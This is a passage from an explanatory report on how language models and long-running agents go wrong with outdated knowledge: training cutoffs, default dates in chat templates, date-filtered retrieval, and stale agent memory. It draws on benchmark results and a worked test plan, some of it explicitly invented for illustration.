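Each reviewer saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. When reviewers also had a correct record of replacements, each caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed those old documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations affected by the deletions each reviewer caught.

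| Reviewer | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four models did worse with the incomplete record than with none. They mostly accepted the record even though they were also given the newer document. Changing the record's entry from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" hardly helped. Warning that the record might omit replacements worked much better for three of the four, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that had been amended but not replaced, compared with none when it relied on the record.

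Two of the researchers' controls are useful for other tests. Besides the amended documents, they included the same citation with an earlier date, when it was still correct. In a pilot, one smaller model flagged almost every old citation regardless of date, so it would have looked like an excellent reviewer if judged only by its catch rate.

### A test plan for one assistant

Suppose a German tenants' association runs an AI assistant that answers questions about rental law. The model's announced training cutoff is June 2026, and the association tests it in March 2027. The rules and results below are invented, except for the rule about emails.

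The staff start with a dated history of each rule, as Nicolaysen did for Norwegian law.

| Rule | Value | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a tenant's objection to a notice | Signed letter | – | 31 December 2024 |
| Form of a tenant's objection to a notice | Email is enough | 1 January 2025 | – |
| Maximum fee for a copy of the lease | €20 | 1 January 2024 | 31 December 2026 |
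| Maximum fee for a copy of the lease | €25 | 1 January 2027 | – |

They collect 40 rules that changed before the cutoff, 40 that changed after it and 40 that haven't changed. The unchanged rules show whether the assistant has started to treat every rule as possibly out of date. Some of these unchanged rules should come from laws that parliament has recently amended in other sections.

For each change, the staff write two questions with the same facts, one dated shortly before the change and one shortly after, such as 10 December 2024 and 10 January 2025 for an objection by email. An assistant that always applies the same rule, whether old or new, gets one of the two right, so the staff have to look at both answers together. They leave out changes where the old and new rules lead to the same answer.

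Next, the staff ask the questions with search switched off to find out what the model itself has learned. *FutureBench* (2026), a test with 3,629 questions about events before and after models' cutoffs, includes a similar check, because an event's date alone doesn't show whether a model has learned about it. The staff then repeat the questions with search switched on, which is how tenants use the assistant.

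They also ask each question without a date in the facts, such as "Can I object by email?", and vary the date they state:

- no date at all
- today's date in the system prompt
- today's date in the question
- a date before the rule changed, once as "Assume today is" and once as "Answer under the law in force on"

The answer should change only when the stated date crosses the date of the rule change. If the answer is right only when the question contains today's date, the model has learned the new rule but doesn't use it by default, like many of the models in the Vietnamese address test. The staff could also state a date in 2028, much as engineers before 2000 set computers' clocks forward. This might expose strange behaviour, but it can't show which answers will be wrong in 2028, because nobody yet knows what the law will be then.

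The staff sort the answers into four groups like Nicolaysen's (*correct*, *outdated*, *otherwise wrong* and *unclear*) and add a fifth, *too new*, for answers that match a later version of the rule than the one in force on the relevant date. An answer that reaches the right conclusion from the wrong version of the law doesn't count as correct. Answers about current law can't be too new, because the latest version is the right one. For 80 questions about current law, two for each rule that changed after the cutoff, the results might look like this.

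| Setting | Correct | Outdated | Otherwise wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search off, no date | 10 | 50 | 12 | 8 |
| Search off, today's date in the question | 12 | 30 | 14 | 24 |
| Search on, today's date in the question | 64 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In this example, the date alone mostly turned outdated answers into unclear ones, and the search supplied the new rules. For the six answers that are still outdated, the staff should check whether the search returned an old document or the model failed to use a new one. Fresher documents probably won't correct the eight that are otherwise wrong, and a single accuracy figure of 80% wouldn't separate the two kinds of error. If the assistant also keeps notes about its users between conversations, the staff should test that memory separately.

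The association should repeat the test with the same settings every month, on the day after any announced change in the law, and whenever its supplier changes the model version. The stored answers need end dates so that staff can find and replace expired ones before each run. A lawyer should check a random sample of real answers every week, because tenants will ask about rules that aren't on the list and the association can't wait for court decisions to learn about mistakes.

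Small changes between two runs may be due to chance. If outdated answers rise from 6 to 10 out of 80, the increase is 5 percentage points, but the standard error is nearly 5 points if the two runs are treated as independent. The staff can learn more by reading the four new errors. If all four concern the same rule, the likely cause is a change in the law or a missing document, and the staff can fix the problem the same day.

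## Ways of bringing a model up to date

Operators can state the current date in the prompt or supply newer information, and developers can train the model further or edit its weights. None of these methods corrects everything the model assumes about the present. For example, when a test shows that an assistant still applies an old rule, its operator can often add the missing document the same day, but the old rule stays in the model's weights, along with its assumption about the current year.

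### Stating the date

The easiest repair is to state the current year in the system prompt. To measure the effect, van Adrichem and colleagues gave the smaller OLMo 2 the line "The current year is", followed in turn by each year from 1900 to 2250. They recorded the year the model stated and the year at which its verbs changed tense.

A version with ordinary post-training stated the right year 50.7% of the time and was off by 6.8 years on average. A second version, fine-tuned with the line "The current year is 2023", stated the right year 94.6% of the time and was off by less than half a year on average. The line contained only 2023 during fine-tuning, and the model learned to copy whatever year appeared there.

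The year given in the prompt had little effect on verb tense. The verbs changed tense at the right year for five of the 351 target years (1.4%) in the first version and six (1.7%) in the second. The change came between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave.

The team repeated the test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families.

| Model | Stated the right year | Verbs changed at the right year |
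|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

Larger models were not reliably better. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma almost always stated the right year, while the 27-billion-parameter one did so less than a third of the time.

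The test is harsher than ordinary use, because it counts near misses as failures and most of the target years are decades from the training data. An operator usually needs to move a model's date by only a year or two. The smaller OLMo 2 got both years right when the prompt gave 2029, about six years after its data ends, but its verbs changed tense at 2024 when the prompt gave 2041.

A prompt can also state when the training data ends, so that the model can compare that date with today's. OpenAI added such a sentence to prompts for GPT-4o mini. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, the company explained that the model makes more mistakes about events from the past year without the sentence.

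The added sentence can be wrong. In 2026, dmarkin reported in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, cited its system prompt as the source, and would not reliably state later facts. OpenAI's documentation gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025. One forum member reproduced the fault, and another got the model to give news up to June 2025 without a web search. The wrong date apparently led the model to answer as if it lacked about a year of its knowledge.

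Developers don't always control the date a model uses. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes an attempt to make tests repeatable by telling four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models did so. GPT-5 mini gave the date as 12 February, which came from OpenAI's system message, and it cited that message in its notes as the reason. These are single answers, so they don't show how often the conflict occurs.

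Adding the current date to a prompt is quick and leaves the model's weights unchanged, just as windowing is quick and leaves stored two-digit years unchanged. But the date is applied less consistently than a pivot year, because a model can use it in one sentence and not in the next, while a program uses its pivot year in every calculation the programmer has changed.

### A default date in the template

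The date in the prompt may come from a file that the operator has never opened. A *chat template* is a short program that converts a conversation into the format the model saw in post-training. SambaNova's *Chat templates* reproduces the one for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which puts the training cutoff (December 2023) and today's date at the top of the system prompt. The operator's software can supply today's date through a setting called *date_string*. If it doesn't, the template fills in 26 July 2024.

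This default is a hard-coded date in the traditional sense, a constant that a programmer typed where the program should have read a clock. It is the same for every user, anyone can find it by searching the file, and one edit removes it. Most date rollover bugs gave correct results for years before they failed, but this default was wrong on 27 July 2024, and the error has grown by one day every day since.

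It also fails silently. Suppose a shop runs Llama 3.1 with the default settings in December 2026, and a customer asks about a two-year guarantee that began in January 2024. The guarantee expired in January 2026, but the model could count correctly from July 2024 and conclude that eighteen months remain.

An update made the tokenizer add the cutoff date and today's date to prompts by default. The user yuchenlin noticed the change by comparing prompts from before and after the update (*new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*). Another user in the thread complained of "massive headaches" from the added text, which nobody had asked for.

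Llama 3.2 was supposed to correct this. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, rstaruch asked whether the date lines were intentional. A member of Meta's Llama team confirmed that they were and said the new version takes the current date automatically. A user replied that it was November and the date was still 26 July 2024. The likely cause is that later Llama templates use the current date only if the software running them provides a function for it, and otherwise use the old fixed date. Developers can override the date by setting *date_string*.

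Two programs can also use different templates for the same weights. Nicolaysen set up a Norwegian version of Llama 3.1 with the template from its documentation, which contains a fixed date. The program that ran the model instead used a template stored in the model's file, which inserted the current date. Nicolaysen had to run the model on a separate copy of the program to get the intended template. To know which date a model receives, an operator therefore has to inspect the final text that the template produces.

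### Shifting the examples or editing the weights

A developer can try to put a new year into the model's weights. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared three ways to do this on the smaller OLMo 2. The first was the fine-tuning on shifted years that had produced a model that behaved as if the year were 2223. The other two were *weight edits*, which calculate a small change to selected weights so that a given phrase leads to a given continuation.

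One edit used the ROME method to change a single layer so that the model would complete "The current year is" with the target year. The other used the MEMIT method to change four layers so that the model would continue phrases such as "In 2030 they" in the tense that would be right in the target year. The team tested the second edit on a sentence opening they had not used to make it.

In the table, each cell gives the year the model stated, then the year at which its verbs changed tense.

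| Target year | Shifted examples | Edit of the stated year | Edit of the verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

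Each edit changed the year it was meant to change and left the other near 2022. The verb edit brought its year to within six years of the target in all eight cases the team tried.

The shifted examples always moved the stated year, but they moved the year at which the verbs changed tense only for some later targets. The verbs probably didn't move at all for the 2017 target. They changed tense at 2020, which is close to 2017, but they also did so when the target was 1988, 2005 or 2008.

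The models with shifted examples changed tense near the right year for 2041 and 2058, but their verbs were badly wrong in other years. The team scored how well the tenses fitted every year from 1900 to 2250, with 0 as a perfect score. A model that gave the past and the future 50% each in every year would score about 0.69. The models with shifted examples scored 1.24 for 2041 and 1.52 for 2058, while the verb edit never scored above 0.10.

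A developer might apply both edits to one model, but these results cover only one edit at a time, on a model with 1 billion weights. Neither edit adds information about recent events, and a model edited to assume the year is 2029 may have lost a useful sign that its information is old.

### Training on newer text

Further training on recent text can update a model's factual knowledge as well as the date it assumes. This is the closest equivalent to widening a date field, because both are the most thorough and most expensive repairs, and both change something that other parts of the system depend on. The developer has to pay for the computing, update the post-training examples, which largely determine the year a model states, and then repeat the pre-release tests.

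Training on new text can also damage older knowledge that people still need, such as past versions of a law. Prior and colleagues describe two research systems that try to limit this loss. ChronosLex trains on legal texts in date order and uses methods that reduce forgetting. LexTempus leaves the main model unchanged and adds a small trainable module whenever new legal text becomes noticeably harder to predict. For each question, it selects the modules that best fit the subject and period. Both systems can adapt to a new law only after text about it exists and somebody has trained on it, so there is always some delay.

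Nor does further training reliably displace the old facts, as the Vietnamese address tests showed.

### Searching for the current answer

Search gives the model newer text to read without changing its weights. It works only if something starts the search, the results contain the right version of the fact, and the model uses that version instead of its memory. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

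The first condition is the difficult one when the model itself decides whether to search. The model has to detect that its information may be out of date, and a question like the one about lead in blood contains no sign of that.

Prior and colleagues tested search on their German legal questions. The OpenAI and Anthropic models could decide whether to search the web and what to search for. For DeepSeek, a separate program always searched and pasted in short extracts from the results.

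They compared this with *date-filtered retrieval* from a collection of dated statutes:

1. A program finds the date of the events in the question.
2. It removes every version of a paragraph that was not in force on that date.
3. The model names the statute that applies.
4. The program selects the paragraphs most similar to the question, or the model picks them from the statute's table of contents.
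5. The model answers with the full text of those paragraphs in front of it.

For the blood sample of 3 March 2017, the second step removes the rule that took effect on 24 August, so the model never receives it. The table shows how often each model got full marks for applying the right version of the law. The last column gives the results for selection from the table of contents.

| Questions | Model | No retrieval | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
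|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after the cutoff | ChatGPT-5.1 | 14% | 17% | 73% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5% | 56% | 71% |
| Older law, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 35% | 45% | 48% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 63% | 68% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 12% | 15% | 47% |
| Older law, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 18% | 31% | 50% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% | 58% | 67% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 10% | 11% | 32% |

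Web search helped the Claude models a great deal but ChatGPT-5.1 hardly at all. It is unclear from these scores whether ChatGPT-5.1 failed to search or searched and used the results poorly. DeepSeek always received search extracts and barely improved, so starting a search is not enough. For ChatGPT-5.2, the share of correct conclusions on older cases fell slightly with web search, from 50% to 47% for one provision and from 43% to 39% for several.

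Web search also favoured new rules. With it, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the events took place after October 2014 than when they were older. Without web search, the differences were not statistically significant. Prior and colleagues attribute this to search engines returning the current text of a law even when the question concerns a past one. They also cite an experiment by Fang and colleagues, who added invented publication dates to passages and found that language models ranked the same content higher when its date was later.

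The two ways of selecting paragraphs gave similar results on questions about changes after the cutoff, but removing the date filter substantially lowered accuracy. Knowing which versions to exclude therefore seems to matter more than how the program selects paragraphs.

The experiment suits the filter because its questions state the date of the events and come from the same collection of statutes that the program searched. Real clients say "last spring" or give no date, so a person or program has to supply one. Someone also has to maintain the collection. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past statutes, so the team relied on buzer.de, a private website. Even with the right text, models often reasoned badly. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right conclusion on 81% of the older cases with one provision, but got full marks for its legal reasoning on only 49%.

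### Supplying the answer instead of a warning

In Wang and colleagues' study of library versions, giving a model a list of recommended versions worked far better than telling it to avoid known flaws. To follow the second instruction, the model would have to recall which flaws affect which version.

The researchers built the list from a vulnerability database, normally choosing the newest release without a known flaw. 8.67% of the libraries had no such release, so some risk was unavoidable. Every model did worse than that, partly because the models also added libraries not on the list and chose versions for those from memory.

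The list also made the code easier to install. On a second set of tasks, the share of MiniMax M2.5's answers whose versions installed and passed an automatic compatibility check rose from 16% to 89%. The warning raised Kimi K2.5's share from 33% to 60%, but Kimi's share of tasks with a known flaw fell only from 55.7% to 54.9%. The warning seems to have made Kimi choose different versions without making them safer.

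Adding up to twenty relevant function descriptions for each recommended version helped little further, and with some models slightly more tasks then contained a flaw. The researchers suggest that the descriptions often covered functions the program didn't need, or conflicted with what the model had learned about another version.

A list of safe versions is also valid only until somebody publishes a new flaw in one of them. An operator has to rebuild the list regularly, but can do so by running one program against one database, without relying on a model to detect the change.

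### How far search solves the problem

Search has arguably solved much of the problem already. With search, Claude Sonnet 3.7 applied the right new law 56% of the time, up from 5%, and the models in the German test have since had several successors. Coding agents that install packages with a command that fetches the latest release avoid old version numbers without having to check whether the versions they learned in training are out of date.

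These successes are strongest where software routinely looks things up. If the model has to decide whether to search, it may not. In the Vietnamese tests, most models that had to answer without reasoning never used the date tool. An operator can make a search compulsory for certain subjects, such as tax or tenancy law, but this makes answers slower and leads to many searches for facts that haven't changed.

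A model can also search with an old year in the query. Suppose somebody asks in 2027 what the minimum wage is, and the model assumes that it is still 2025. It searches for "minimum wage 2025", finds an official page with the correct figure for 2025, and gives that figure with a link, which makes the outdated answer more convincing. None of these studies counted such queries, so it is unclear how common they are, but an old default date in a template makes them more likely. The examples for built-in web search in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation include the line "Today Date: 23 July 2024". If a developer copies one without changing the date, the model may search for pages from 2024.

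A program could catch some of these queries by comparing any year in them with the current year. It could not simply replace the year, because an employee owed back pay from 2025 needs the page that the 2025 query finds.

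## Agents that run for months

A chat assistant needs a price or a tax rate for one answer, but an agent that works for months reuses the same facts while contracts, laws and software change. The agent also keeps notes and half-finished work, which go out of date separately from the model's weights.

### Three clocks

An agent can make errors because its model's training cutoff is long past, a stored note is old, or the agent hasn't recently checked what it is about to act on.

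A furniture workshop starts using a purchasing agent on 1 February 2027. The training data for the agent's model ends in June 2026. On 3 February, the agent stores a note that Northway supplies the workshop's cartons. On 1 March, the workshop switches to Eastfield. The agent's only hint of the change is a message from the manager on 23 March, which mentions that Eastfield's driver comes on Tuesdays. On Friday 7 May, the agent reads the instructions for the workshop's purchasing software, prepares an order for cartons and waits for approval. On Sunday 9 May, the software's developer changes the order format. On Monday 10 May, the manager approves the order and the agent sends it.

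| What changed | Date of change | What the agent relied on | Age on 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase tax rose from 20% to 21% | 1 January | The rate in its training data | 10 months |
| The carton supplier | 1 March | Its note of 3 February | 3 months |
| The order format | 9 May | The instructions it read on 7 May | 3 days |

A single order can contain all three errors. Only the wrong format causes a visible error, because the software rejects the order. Once somebody corrects the format, Northway will accept the order, and on £10,000 of cartons the old tax rate leaves the budget £100 short. The rejected format was also the newest information, so age alone doesn't reliably show what has expired.

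Each kind of information needs its own update. A newer model may have the right tax rate but will still read the Northway note. Restarting the agent makes it reread the software's instructions, but it also rereads the note. Deleting all the notes removes the error along with everything useful the agent has recorded since February.

An agent's notes can also make an old fact look recent. Suppose the agent writes "purchase tax is 20%" in its notes in February, from memory. In April, the workshop switches to a model with training data up to January 2027, which includes the new rate. The new model may still use the old rate, because the note is a month newer than its training data. The note's date only shows when the agent wrote it, which may be long after anyone last checked the rate, so a note also needs a source.

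### Elapsed time

The workshop's model processes nothing between Friday and Monday, and the next text it receives is the approval. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model observes tokens, not elapsed time. Without a timestamp, it can't distinguish a three-day wait from a three-second one.

Models handle limits they can count, such as a number of turns, better than limits in clock time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents negotiating within a fixed number of turns almost always reached a deal. Under a clock-time limit, they often did much better if the researchers kept stating how much time remained.

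Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models account for elapsed time when they decide whether to use a tool. In their TicToc dataset, an agent has already looked something up, such as a share price, and the user then asks a question that the earlier result might answer. The agent can answer directly or call the tool again. The 76 scenarios range from regulations, which rarely change, to auctions, which change within seconds.

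The team made three versions of each of 1,864 conversations, with the same wording but a different gap before the final question. At least five people judged each version, and the team kept the 3,016 versions, out of 5,592, for which they clearly preferred one choice. A model's score is

½ × (share of "call again" cases in which it called the tool + share of "answer directly" cases in which it didn't)

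A model that always calls the tool scores ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as guessing.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. The three versions look identical to the model in that case, so there was little room for a better score. More surprisingly, no model scored above 65% when every message had a timestamp, even though people found these cases clear. Most models simply called the tool more often, including when people thought it unnecessary.

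A partial explanation is that fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts from six Qwen3 models contained a timestamp. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, as if they were measuring time by the number of turns.

A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but barely helped most other models. Further training worked much better and produced large gains on scenarios it had not included, though the team tried it only on models with up to 8 billion weights.

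These models all date from 2025 or earlier, but newer agents still have trouble with timing. In *Words to World* (2026), agents controlled a simulated home that kept changing while they worked. On 15 tasks with timing requirements, Claude Code with Opus 5 met all the requirements on 10, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 8 with each of two models. Another agent sometimes failed to schedule a later action when it was supposed to. Fifteen tasks are too few to rank the agents.

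TicToc treats a needless call and a missed one as equally bad, but in practice their costs differ. The formula for expired facts, 1 − e^(−rt), can help here. An agent should check a fact again when

(1 − e^(−rt)) × (cost of acting on an outdated fact) > (cost of checking)

Suppose the workshop's order format changes twice a year on average and a failed order wastes £50 of staff time. After three days, *rt* is 2 × 3/365, or about 0.016, so the chance of a change is about 1.6% and the expected loss is about 80p. If rereading the instructions costs a few pence, the agent should reread them, even though the format will be unchanged more than 98 times out of 100.

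### Elapsed time outside the prompt

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, propose a way to supply elapsed time without writing it in the prompt. Ordinary software measures the seconds τ since some event, such as the last time the agent fetched a page. It turns them into 31 numbers, which are the sine and cosine of τ/T for 15 values of T between 2 seconds and a week, plus log(1 + τ). The fast waves distinguish seconds and the slow ones distinguish days. At 35 places in the model, these numbers then adjust the activations:

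h′ = h + α × (γ × h + β)

Here h is one of the activations, and small trained components calculate γ and β from the 31 numbers. The strength of the adjustment, α, starts at zero, so the model behaves normally until training changes α.

The team added these components to a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights and left its original weights unchanged. In the test, the model chose one of four actions. If a stored page is valid for an hour, for example, the model should reuse it after 30 minutes and fetch it again after two hours.

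| How the model received the elapsed time | Right action |
|---|---|
| Through the hidden channel | 93% |
| Hidden time set to zero | 55% |
| Hidden time taken from another example | 33% |
| In the prompt, after similar training | 99% |
| In the prompt, without further training | 37% |

When the hidden time was false, the model usually chose the action that would have been right at that time, so it was using the hidden time. But a timestamp in the prompt worked even better after similar training, which suggests that the training mattered more than how the model received the time. The advantage of the hidden channel is that text from a user or a web page can't change the time it carries, although a forged clock signal could.

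The method also generalised poorly to questions about usage limits alone, where accuracy was only 51%. Usage limits had appeared in training only in combination with other rules. A short program answers every question in the test correctly, and Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks. The workshop could use a few lines of code to discard any software instructions more than a day old.

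### Notes that go out of date

The manager's message about Eastfield's driver doesn't explicitly contradict the Northway note, so the agent has to infer that the supplier has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *implicit conflict*. In one of its examples, a user who cycles to work every day mentions a broken leg months later.

STALE contains 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes that it does, for example by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request whose answer depends on the change, such as a request for a week's commuting plan.

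The table shows how often five systems answered correctly. LightMem and CUPMem are memory programs, and both use GPT-4o mini to write their answers.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
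| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Models that recognised a fact was outdated did not always act on the new one. Qwen3.5 acted on the new fact about half as often on ordinary requests as on direct questions, and almost never when the question assumed the old fact. Direct questions are also the least realistic, because people rarely ask an assistant whether its notes are current. The workshop's manager is more likely to write "Northway takes two days, so please order today".

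The models did worse when the new statement was about a different subject from the old one. On direct questions, Gemini got 92% right when both statements were about the same thing, such as where the user lives, but 69% when the new statement only implied the change, as with the broken leg.

LightMem retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of the questions with a false assumption, but still answered 99% of those wrongly. The problem began earlier, when LightMem stored the new statement. The old statement was among the three notes closest to the new one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these old notes as needing an update.

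CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype. Whenever new information arrives, a model decides whether to keep each related note, end it, replace it or mark it "unknown". This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it remained well behind Gemini on ordinary requests.

Some of the required inferences are doubtful. In one example, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, and the answer counted as correct is that the user no longer lives there. But the user might be on holiday, so a careful assistant would ask.

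### Old versions next to the new one

An agent that stores a note about the new supplier but keeps the old note may retrieve both. In *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), the memory contains facts such as "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, later, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Both match a question about Sagan's current team equally well. In tests on 468 Wikidata facts that had changed, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

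The main comparison is between two memories that returned the same statement first for all 468 questions. One had kept every version of each fact, so older versions could appear among the next four results, while the other had kept only the newest. Two models then answered the questions from the five results.

| Model | Memory keeps | Right answers without dates | Right answers with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
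| Qwen2.5 14B | Every version | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| | Only the newest | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | Every version | 68.4% | 95.7% |
| | Only the newest | 97.9% | 97.2% |

Without dates, the old versions lowered Qwen's score by 65.6 percentage points and GLM's by 29.5. The two memories would have scored the same on a test that checked only the first search result.

The same effect can make a sensible fix reduce accuracy. Sorting the best matches by date put the current fact first 93% of the time, up from 46%, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 56% to 33%. Reversing the order of the results turned this loss into a gain, perhaps because the newest fact then came last, just before the question.

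In StaleBench, showing the year beside each fact nearly closed the gap, whereas timestamps helped little in TicToc. A model in StaleBench only has to pick the later of two dates, but in TicToc it has to judge how quickly a share price or a regulation is likely to change.

Murshed also tested existing memory programs on 150 facts. Graphiti correctly marked most replaced facts as invalid, but its default search did not use these marks. When the search put valid facts first, the share of correct answers rose from 59% to 89%. A newer version of Mem0 no longer included the step that compares new information with old. An updating method called ERASE removed outdated facts but, with the smaller model, also deleted facts about unrelated people.

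### One changed fact and the conclusions built on it

Replacing the Northway note doesn't correct the conclusions the agent drew from it. The agent may also have noted that cartons arrive two days after an order, and so decided to reorder when 100 are left. If Eastfield takes a week to deliver, the workshop will run out of cartons even though the supplier note is now correct. Telstra's engineers likewise had to correct the address records separately from the clocks.

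Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace such consequences with a network of links between notes. Applied to the workshop, their method works like this:

1. The agent stores that Eastfield is the supplier, and a model compares this with the existing notes.
2. The Northway note becomes *superseded*.
3. That note supported the two-day delivery time, which becomes *needs verification*.
4. The reorder level used the delivery time, so it becomes *historical only*.
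5. Notes without a link to Northway stay *active*, even if they also mention cartons.

The program deletes nothing. When the agent searches its memory, active notes rank higher for questions about the present, and superseded notes rank higher for questions about the past. The program separately checks the question for outdated assumptions. Programs called truth maintenance systems already withdrew conclusions in this way in the 1970s, long before language models.

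On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. Much of this success came from the check for outdated assumptions. Without it, errors on the 100 questions with such an assumption rose from 3 to 50. Without tracing, total errors rose only from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had just six old notes, and the model received five entries at a time, so its input usually included the new information anyway.

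The researchers also supplied the links between notes, which a real agent would have to work out for itself, and that may be the hard part. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, cites a benchmark on which memory systems carried a change through to dependent notes only 3% of the time. The tracing method also needs more computing. PACMI made 400 extra model calls during the test, compared with 100 for the methods with the next-highest count, mostly because it checked the assumptions in every question.

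### Dating, replacing and checking notes

The agent can keep the Northway note and give it a validity interval that ends on 28 February. Databases have long distinguished *valid time*, when a fact holds in the world, from *transaction time*, when the system recorded it. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) applies the same distinction to a code assistant's memory. For the workshop, Eastfield's valid time starts on 1 March and its transaction time on 23 March. With both dates, an auditor could see that an order sent to Northway on 10 March was a mistake, but one the agent could not have detected at the time.

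Keeping old versions of facts and recording that they have ended both take space. In *MEMAUDIT*, Bhargava and Barrento (2026) calculated the best possible selection of notes for memories of limited size. Without entries that mark a fact as no longer true, the best selection preserved only 52% of the achievable value in the smallest memory they report and 82% in the largest. The examples were artificial and had many updates, but they suggest that an agent short of space shouldn't drop its end dates first.

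*Replacement on writing* means that a memory system stops treating an old fact as current as soon as a new one arrives. Deng and Sinchaisri tested this in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) with 1,200 unfinished messages that an assistant had to complete from memory. Outdated values appeared in 70.3% of the prompts without replacement and in none with it.

That perfect result depends on recognising that two statements are about the same thing. When the researchers made the program miss 20% of these matches, 37% of the prompts contained outdated values. When they made it wrongly match unrelated facts 20% of the time, 22.5% of the questions lost their current value. This error is harder to notice because nothing in the prompt looks wrong. In free-form conversations, models recognised at most 6.2% of the updates. Facts that arrive late also cause errors, unless the program sorts facts by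 the date they took effect instead of the date they arrived.

Replacement also can't help if nobody tells the agent about a change. In that case, the agent has to *check on reading*, which means looking up a note's source before using the note. Every check takes time and money, so the agent has to choose which notes to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave six Claude and GPT models six notes and let them look up the sources of two. One note contained a restriction that ruled out the most tempting option, but a newer record had withdrawn it.

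The models checked that note only about one time in five, and about three in four decisions followed it. In a purchasing version, the note ruled out a cheap supplier because of unreliable deliveries, although two later quarters of data showed that its deliveries had become reliable. The models chose the supplier in 38 of 150 runs. When the software replaced one of their two checks with the right one, they chose it in 130. The scenario also contained a date error, because a contract expired too soon for the switch. After this was corrected, the models chose the supplier in 36 runs without the replaced check and 146 with it.

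Adding one sentence that told the models to check notes limiting an option they were considering worked about as well as forcing the right check. The instruction suited this test because the outdated note was of exactly that kind. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each note did not clearly change what the models checked.

The check must also compare dates. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a check in which a model judged whether each retrieved note was relevant. It took about eight times as long and did not solve the problem, because an outdated note is just as relevant as a current one.

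### Undoing what an agent has done

A person who corrects the workshop's agent in May has to deal with its actions as well as its notes:

1. End the Northway note on 28 February, and add Eastfield from 1 March.
2. Check the delivery time and the reorder level that depended on Northway.
3. List the orders the agent has sent to Northway since 1 March, and decide which to cancel or return.
4. Test the result with three kinds of question, as in STALE: "Who supplies our cartons?", "Since Northway takes two days, when should we order?" and "Please order more cartons".

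The third step requires a record of which note led to which order. Ding and colleagues found that few systems offer a way to roll back a bad memory. None of the benchmark groups they reviewed measures how well an agent recovers from one or what resources recovery takes.

### Risks that grow with autonomy

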